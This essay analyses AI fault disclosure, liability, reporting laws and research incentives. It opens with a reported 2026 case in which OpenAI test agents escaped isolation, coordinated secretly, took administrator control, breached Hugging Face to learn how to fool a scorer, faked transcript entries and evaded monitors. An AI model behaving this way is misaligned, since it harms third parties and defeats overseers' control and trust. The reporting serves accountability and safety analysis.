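In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks with software tools, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took credentials and some internal data and copied four private code repositories.

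Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but says the company did not know which model the system used. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, which it ran on its own machines.

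OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this. Its technical report of 26 August, which Axios summarised in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), gives the dates. According to OpenAI:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, which became an improvised message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using it and saw other agents reaching the internet without permission.
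- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a security test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the software store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter rules and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- The agents found another way out on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
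- On 17 July, having read Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July, informed Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack almost by accident. It found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face also had the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might have traced the attack without help. Still, OpenAI acted as a concerned customer for three days while it held most of the evidence needed to identify the attacker.

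According to the technical report, the warnings did not reach the right people in a way that made their significance clear. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had focused them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this claim rests on its own analysis.

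OpenAI also reviewed the agents' reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had increased sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would have missed that increase.

#### What METR found

OpenAI invited METR, the evaluator, to examine the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

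Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had started with tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

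OpenAI (2026) initially wrote, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to obtain the solutions to the test. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not remove the reason for the attack.

METR also found that the agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. The examples METR saw were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out that it had missed less obvious ones. Investigators usually rely on such transcripts to establish what a model did, so a provider can be wrong about an incident even when it reports everything it has.

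The investigation's agreed questions concerned the agents between 26 June and 13 July. They did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's own conduct, including its handling of the investigation. The findings on what the agents did are therefore independent, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and why they let the test continue comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's public account grew over time, which is reasonable during an investigation, and OpenAI had labelled its first findings preliminary. But its 21 July post did not mention the earlier warning signs, so someone who read only that post would have thought the trouble began in July. The post also described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later OpenAI corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. The same update disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to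 get into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests.

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reports, both Anthropic and Meta said that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The attack may have prompted these companies to search their own logs, or it may have made an admission less damaging, and the dates fit either explanation.

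### What the companies volunteered

Both providers also published facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Outsiders had no obvious way to learn that OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April 2025 update, or that its staff had let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Anthropic did not have to mention the workaround from December 2024. OpenAI's technical report describes training in which agents sometimes earned rewards for getting round the rules. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for a successful solution.

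A company interested only in looking good would probably have left most of this out. But in all three cases the public already knew that something had gone wrong, and a detailed explanation can help a company at that point. Users who suspect a provider of quietly making its model worse to save money will find an explanation about software bugs reassuring. This is the situation described earlier, in which managers release information once investors already fear something worse. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how the companies behave when nobody has complained.

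System cards are better evidence on that point, because a provider publishes them with the model. The Claude Fable 5 card has a paragraph on weakened answers, in which Anthropic disclosed an unwelcome fact before anyone else had noticed it. If Anthropic had omitted the paragraph, users might not have found out for months. Unfortunately, other providers could conclude that candour would hurt them.

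The cards also leave gaps. OpenAI writes them for major launches, so it did not write one for the GPT-4o update. The company admitted that it had said too little in the release notes about what had changed. It promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and be willing to block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the ratings look good.

OpenAI's decision to invite METR in was more unusual. OpenAI's own report ran to 37 pages and the outside analysis to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. OpenAI kept the right to remove non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except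 where its report notes otherwise.

METR knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. It acknowledges that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### What the cases can show

The intervals between the fault and the disclosure differ widely:

| | Fault or attack began | Provider told those affected | Detailed account |
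|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 25 April 2025 | After 4 days | After 7 days |
| Claude misrouting | 5 August 2025 | Within 35 days | After 43 days |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July 2026 | After 9 days | After 46 days |

Most of the delay in giving first notice came before the provider understood what had happened. Once OpenAI had evidence of its agents' role in the attack, it told Hugging Face the same day. None of the three cases shows a provider that fully understood a harmful fault and then went months without disclosing it.

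That is weak evidence that providers don't do this, because a fault becomes a case history only if outsiders notice it or the provider reports it. If a provider found that its model's refusals differed by dialect, fixed the problem in the next version and told no one, there would be no case to study, so the three histories can't show how many such problems providers have concealed.

Someone with access to a provider's internal records could roughly estimate how many faults a model has, including those nobody has found. Suppose the provider has a private list of 40 faults, and outsiders working separately have found 20, of which 10 are on the list. The outsiders have then found a quarter of the provider's faults. If they have found the same share of all faults, the total is about 80, of which 30 are known only to the provider and another 30 to nobody. The true total is probably higher, because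 obvious faults are easy for both sides to find, which makes the overlap larger than chance would produce. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The calculation requires the private list, which an embedded evaluator might see but an outside researcher would not.

The cases are better evidence on whether a provider "knows" about a fault in any simple sense. The economic models treat a provider as one person who either has the information or doesn't. In each of these companies, some employees had part of the information: testers who felt that a model was off, engineers who had patched an odd error, and on-call staff who had seen agents using a message board. Nobody had put the parts together. Such a provider has nothing definite to conceal, and it could truthfully say that it knew of no problem. Rules that apply only to what a company "knows" may therefore miss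 many faults that its staff have half noticed.

These accounts may also make the confusion sound more innocent than it was, since each company wrote its own. State officials are better placed than researchers to check. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its technical report, and attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents may show how the staff who saw the June alert interpreted it, which OpenAI's report covers in a single sentence.

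## How liability and reporting duties change what companies choose to know

State officials asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. Such records matter because a company's liability can depend on what its staff knew and when. A provider's lawyers may therefore conclude that having fewer tests on file would reduce the company's legal risk. If the company then runs fewer tests, subtle problems will go unnoticed.

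### What a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by a product can usually sue its maker on several grounds. In a negligence claim, she has to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and harmed her as a result. Under strict product liability, she has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, even if the company was careful. The two overlap in practice, because American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger they would not expect.

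Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. One reason to plead both is that strict liability covers products, and a court might decide that a chatbot is a service. Florida is also treating ChatGPT as a defective product in its suit against OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

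During a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, goes much further in the United States than in most of Europe. It covers emails, chat messages and draft reports as well as finished tests. A company that expects to be sued must stop deleting relevant records, and if it deliberately destroys them, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company. A tenant suing over the dialect gap could therefore ask the provider for every comparison it had made between dialects.

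### The argument for not looking

The argument that liability discourages testing has four steps:

1. A test leaves a record.
2. In a lawsuit, the claimant can obtain the record and use it to prove that the company knew about the fault.
3. A company that knew is more likely to lose, and may owe more.
4. The company can therefore save money by testing less, or by having its lawyers commission the tests so that the results stay confidential.

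Tests leave records, but a provider has traffic logs, complaints and staff messages even if it never runs a test. If an engineer suggests comparing a model's results across dialects and a manager replies that it would be better not to know, that exchange is probably worse for the company than a bad test result.

Discovery also produces evidence that helps the company. A provider accused of carelessness will want to show the jury that it tested for the fault and fixed what it found. Many faults, particularly subtle ones, never lead to a lawsuit, so the risk that a claimant will read the results of a given test is often small.

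The claim that ignorance protects a company is the weakest step in the argument, because courts also consider what the company should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. California's strict liability for failure to warn likewise covers risks unknown to the manufacturer if the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed them.

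Actual knowledge still worsens a company's legal position in one important way. Juries can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety. This risk falls mainly on companies that find a fault and leave it alone, because promptly repairing a fault is not conscious disregard.

"Should have known" is also a weak standard for subtle problems. A claimant would have to persuade the court that a careful company would have run this comparison out of thousands of possible ones. The new AI laws give her little help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) found that California and the EU expect developers to assess serious risks but leave the methods largely undefined, and that experts don't agree on the best ones. Her case would be easier once a rival provider or a university had published a dialect test,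 because the defendant could no longer call the idea far-fetched.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider can spend $2 million to test for a defect that has a 10% chance of existing. Fixing the defect would cost $20 million, and leaving it would lead to an expected $50 million in liability.

If the provider tests, it pays 2 for the test and has a 10% chance of paying 20 for the fix, so testing costs 4 on average. If it doesn't test, its expected cost depends on the law:

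| Average cost in $ million | Doesn't test | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for defects it knew about | 0 | 4 |
| Liable for unknown defects too | 5 | 4 |

A provider that only wants to save money will skip the test under the first rule and run it under the second.

Negligence law falls between the two, because a court might decide that the provider should have known. If the chance of that is 60%, not testing costs 3 and the provider still skips the test. Testing is cheaper only if the chance exceeds 80%, so courts have to punish ignorance reliably to make the provider test.

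Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Assuming that the liability equals the harm, testing and fixing cost 4 and prevent an expected loss of 5, so a company that skipped them would be negligent. A court with all these figures could decide easily, but in a real case the two sides would argue about every one.

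Even a rule that covers unknown defects can fail to make testing worthwhile. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps that rule:

| Average cost in $ million | Doesn't test | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Victims trace only half the harm to the provider | 2.5 | 4 |
| The test misses half of all defects | 5 | 5.5 |
| The fix costs 80 instead of 20 | 5 | 7 |
| A positive result would also let earlier victims prove claims worth 30 | 5 | 7 |

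The first two changes are typical of subtle problems, which victims rarely notice and small tests often miss.

When the fix costs 80, the provider would rather pay the expected 50 in liability, so testing saves it nothing. If the provider could instead avoid the liability by spending 5 to warn deployers about the fault, testing would cost 2.5 and be well worth it.

The last row applies only to a product already in use. Before release, the product has not yet harmed anyone, so a bad result exposes the company to far less liability. Liability is therefore likely to discourage monitoring after release more than testing beforehand, which is unfortunate because many subtle problems appear only in use.

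### How companies' own evidence reaches court

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

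Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company told the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. The state also relies on research that OpenAI chose to publish. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two examples, an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and a paper a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

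Florida's complaint against OpenAI similarly quotes the company's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o's answers after an update were "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A provider's lawyer could reasonably cite both suits as a reason to publish less.

But California also faults OpenAI for withholding information. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In September, the company had published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean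 towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*).

The complaint also conflicts with OpenAI's published timeline. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in its technical report OpenAI credits an internal alert on 19 July. Legal discovery could settle this. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account, though a settlement before trial could prevent that.

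The civil penalties may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it tests, which would probably matter more to the company.

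#### Monitoring as proof of knowledge

A provider's routine monitoring can also become evidence. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in *Raine v. OpenAI* (The Independent, *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*). The parents allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

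In another suit, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

Claims like these are easier to bring against a company that screens conversations than against one that doesn't. But the claimants object that OpenAI did too little with the information it had. A provider that stopped screening would have fewer embarrassing records, but it would also have to explain to a jury why it had stopped checking for signs that teenagers were suicidal.

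#### The social-media trials

Jurors in two trials have already seen internal research and staff messages from social-media companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their products had harmed her as a child.

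Filings in related cases describe Project Mercury, a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege Meta dropped the research because it disliked the results. Meta says the method was flawed.

People disagree about whether such cases discourage research. The best evidence that they do is the testimony two former Meta researchers gave to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. They said that after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021, the company's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022.

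Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can approve many studies and still avoid the most dangerous questions. The testimony is also weak evidence about the effect of liability. Haugen's leak brought Meta bad press and hostile hearings years before any jury verdict, and those alone might have made its lawyers cautious.

### When the deployer is liable

A deployer can be liable for a model it didn't build and can't inspect. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could wait until after his flight to claim a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt did not have to prove that anyone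 at the airline knew about the error.

*Mobley v. Workday* could have much larger consequences. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he is suing Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

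Mobley's main claims concern unequal results, which can be unlawful even if nobody intended them. The same principle could apply to the housing association if most speakers of the dialect belong to one ethnic group, and not having checked would be a poor defence.

The association could try to recover its losses from the provider, but contracts make this difficult. Providers commonly cap their liability to a customer at about a year's fees. Many also promise to cover a customer's losses through an indemnity, but this usually applies to copyright claims rather than wrong answers. An association that pays £20,000 a year for a model and settles with its tenants for £300,000 might get £20,000 back. The cap doesn't bind the tenants, because they never signed the contract.

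Liability caps can leave nobody with a reason to test. Suppose the provider bears $10 million of the defect's $50 million expected liability, and 100 deployers bear $400,000 each. The provider would rather pay the $10 million than spend $20 million on a fix, so testing would only raise its average cost from $1 million to $3 million. Each deployer has an expected loss of $40,000 and will not pay $2 million for a test. The deployers could share the test for $20,000 each, which would be worthwhile if they had a cheap way to work around the fault, but someone would have to organise them.

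#### Insurance

Insurers could do some of that organising. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary policies currently cover most of the risk from AI agents without mentioning it or charging for it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and some have begun writing exclusions to end it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

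Subtle problems are especially hard to insure because one fault can affect many customers at once. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should, at least for now, exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's provider. That makes sense for the insurer, but it would leave the housing association without cover for the kind of fault it is least able to detect.

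The same report recommends basing premiums partly on test results and requiring a technical investigation before an insurer settles a major claim. Both measures would reward companies for looking for problems. The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI risks and stands to gain from a market for such insurance, although the other contributors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

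Applying for insurance gives a business a reason not to look for risks, because it must tell the insurer about any it knows of. British law limits this incentive by requiring the business to disclose what a reasonable search would have revealed, even if it never searched.

### Making it safer to look

The usual way to protect a sensitive test is to have a lawyer commission it. Legal privilege then protects communications made to obtain legal advice from disclosure to the other side in a lawsuit. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the provider would still have to produce its traffic logs. The engineers who could fix the fault may also never see the report. Privilege can also fail, as it did in October 2025, when a judge in Washington, DC ruled that it did not protect communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised staff to limit or remove research findings that might create liability.

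American lending law has a better-designed rule. A lender can test itself for discrimination, for example by sending in pairs of matched applicants, and keep the results privileged. It must correct any likely violation it finds, and it loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. The privilege covers new information created by the test, but not analysis of existing loan files. The same rule for AI providers would protect a test that asks a model the same questions in two dialects. It would not protect an analysis of refusals already in the logs, although the logs are often better evidence of a rare fault.

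Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others in aviation, removed their names and published the lessons. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Trout and colleagues propose a similar voluntary database for AI. They also cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from malpractice claims and helped to sharply reduce patient deaths.

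Anonymity would be harder for AI providers than for pilots, because there are so few providers that a detailed report would often identify the company. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. They would still help deployers learn about faults found elsewhere.

Texas has tried a limited safe harbour, a rule that protects companies which meet certain conditions. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or internal review and follows a recognised risk-management framework. This reduces the penalty for looking, but it only applies to claims under that law. An injured person can still sue for negligence. (Promises not to punish outside researchers address a different problem and come later.)

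Every protection of this kind disadvantages the people who were harmed. If the provider's test of the dialect gap is privileged, the tenants may be unable to prove their case. The lending rule handles this best because it protects the lender only if the lender fixes the fault.

### Duties to report

Lawmakers can also require companies to report what they find. The main laws stood as follows in early December 2026:

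| Law | Status | What the company must disclose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Serious safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
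| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Usually 15 days, sooner for the gravest |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Relevant evidence, to a claimant with a plausible case | Set by the court |

The American laws are aimed at disasters. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An update that makes a model flatter its users would not qualify, nor would a gap in how a model treats different dialects. The EU's definition is wider and includes breaches of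 laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover discrimination.

A duty to report incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them, for the same reason that liability can. New York's law partly addresses this by starting the reporting period when a company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The duty could then apply once engineers had partly noticed a problem, even if no one had confirmed it.

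#### Whistleblowers

Deliberate ignorance is much riskier for a company when staff can safely report their suspicions. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Its protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a tester worried about dialects would have to rely on general employment law. New York's act also leaves whistleblowers to general employment law. In the EU, the existing whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it also protects contractors and former staff.

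State officials think employees know things they have not disclosed publicly. In August 2026 a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect staff who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, an allegation no court has yet tested.

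#### The new European rules

The Product Liability Directive comes closest to the second rule in the worked example, under which a company doesn't benefit from ignorance. It treats software, including AI models, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. EU countries may let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so skipping an available test doesn't help it avoid liability.

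The directive also makes it harder for providers to benefit from missing evidence. If a claimant has a plausible case and the provider fails to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective, though the provider can try to rebut this. A judge can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

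But the directive allows compensation for only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A tenant whose damp flat made her ill after the model refused to help might have a claim, but a tenant who only waited longer for a repair, or who could prove only that the model treated her dialect worse, would not. A model snapshot released before the deadline also stays under the old rules unless the provider substantially changes it.

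## How reputation and funding shape what gets studied

Most subtle problems will never reach a court, so a company deciding whether to look for them will often think more about its reputation and budget than about being sued. Outside researchers also have reputations and budgets to protect.

### Three filters

Before the public reads about a problem, someone must choose to study it, someone must decide to write up the result, and someone must decide how to describe it. Suppose an engineer at the provider proposes a study of the dialect gap. Her manager may turn it down because offensive language seems more urgent. If she runs the study anyway, the result may stay in an internal document. If the company publishes the study, it may report strong performance across varieties of English in the summary and mention the gap only in an appendix.

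Readers can miss most problems even if no researcher lies. If researchers study half of the awkward questions, write up half of the results and describe half of those plainly, readers will hear clearly about one problem in eight. Careful readers can correct for the framing by checking the appendix, but they can't correct for questions that researchers never studied.

### What providers study and report

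*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on providers' motives, drawn from ten interviews with people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee said evaluations often run only if they help the product win customers, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. They added that bias gets reasonable attention but that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another interviewee said business customers worry most about toxic output, because it already appears in their risk plans, and less about bias or uneven performance. The dialect gap would therefore be unlikely to be studied at all.

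Reputation also affects what companies write up. A third interviewee said that companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. The published record fits this explanation. Developers used to report energy use and emissions fairly often, so they evidently know how to measure them, but they have largely stopped. Meta likewise gave detailed bias results for its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but only vague mentions for its most recent release. Some other gaps, however, exist because nobody has a good method for measuring privacy risks or the working conditions of content moderators.

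Reuel and colleagues also scored reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on seven social impacts. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This probably overstates the difference, because the researchers found the third-party evaluations by searching for work on each impact. A paper about bias will give details about bias, while a developer's report scores zero on every impact it leaves out.

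*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and loss of skills as neglected AI risks, suggests that companies favour work on risks that regulation already covers, such as hate speech. It adds that early progress on manageable risks helps a company build trust in its product. These suggestions rest largely on the authors' perception, but they agree with the interviews.

### Counting the papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues tried to measure which questions companies choose to study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington.

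They searched for papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "alignment", then used an OpenAI language model to filter out those that weren't safety and reliability research. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies, which they sorted into eight categories using the same kind of model. Company work increasingly concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias, which would include the dialect gap, had become almost entirely academic.

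For the comparison between companies and universities, the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This gave the universities 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies 1,527. A separate keyword search covered all of these, including papers outside the safety group, for eight subjects that matter once people are using a model. About 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers matched. Dividing the counts for each subject by the totals gives the rates in the last two columns:

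| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy (false facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
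| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about medicine and misinformation less than half as often as universities did. They wrote about accuracy twice as often, which makes commercial sense because customers notice invented facts and broken code. Both groups paid about equally little attention to flattery and persuasion, and neither produced any papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with a model.

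Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of models in use. A difference between 4% and 6% is weak evidence for singling out companies, and it depends on the choice of keywords. The keywords for the medical search covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search could miss a paper about patients and their doctors. The sample also leaves out system cards, where companies publish many of their safety results. The researchers belong to the AI Disclosures Project, which argues for more openness. Their conclusion supports that argument, so the framing filter may apply to them as well. A peer-reviewed version by Strauss and colleagues (2026) uses the same sample, so it can't show whether companies' research changed after March 2025.

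More recent figures suggest that the whole field neglects models in use. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits. Among papers on AI ethics, each share was about 5%. The study doesn't separate companies from universities, but university researchers rarely have a provider's logs, so they may avoid these questions because they lack data rather than interest.

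Silva also found several papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. This resembles the housing association's problem, but the papers describe it as an ethics issue, so a provider's safety team might never read them. The study's definition of safety excludes most research on social bias, which partly explains the split, so Silva also checked the wording of 254 papers about race. Only three described racial harm in safety terms.

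### Deployers with something to lose

A deployer has its own reasons not to test. Suppose the housing association's director announced the new help page in the local newspaper and closed part of the call centre to pay for it. She would now gain little from a dialect test, because a good result would only confirm what she has already told the board, and a bad one would make her decision look careless.

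If her staff find the gap anyway, they will probably report it only to the provider. The tenants know the help page as the association's service, so a public report would damage the association first. It would also help other landlords, who paid nothing for the test. In its annual report, the association might say only that some tenants still prefer to phone.

The director would have had much less to lose before she signed the contract, because she could have blamed any fault on the supplier and chosen another. An organisation is therefore likely to get a more honest assessment of a model before buying it than after launching it, though only a review after launch can use real tenants' questions.

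### Researchers who need something from the company

Outside researchers may have no product to defend but still need data, computing power, a grant or a job. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, argues that universities are vulnerable because they depend on companies for data and computing power. METR admitted to a similar pressure when it wrote about OpenAI's agents.

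Such ties are common in social-media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the research in top journals had ties to industry, through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, that its authors should have disclosed. Most did not disclose them. Reviewers and editors often had undisclosed ties too. Papers with industry ties were less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. For example, a researcher with ties might study why people share false stories but not whether the ranking system promotes them.

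A company could produce this pattern without pressuring anyone, by choosing to work with scientists who already prefer convenient questions. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* traces industry ties to a select group of researchers with long-standing relationships. The effect on published research would be much the same as that of pressure, since awkward subjects could go unstudied even if every paper were honest and competent.

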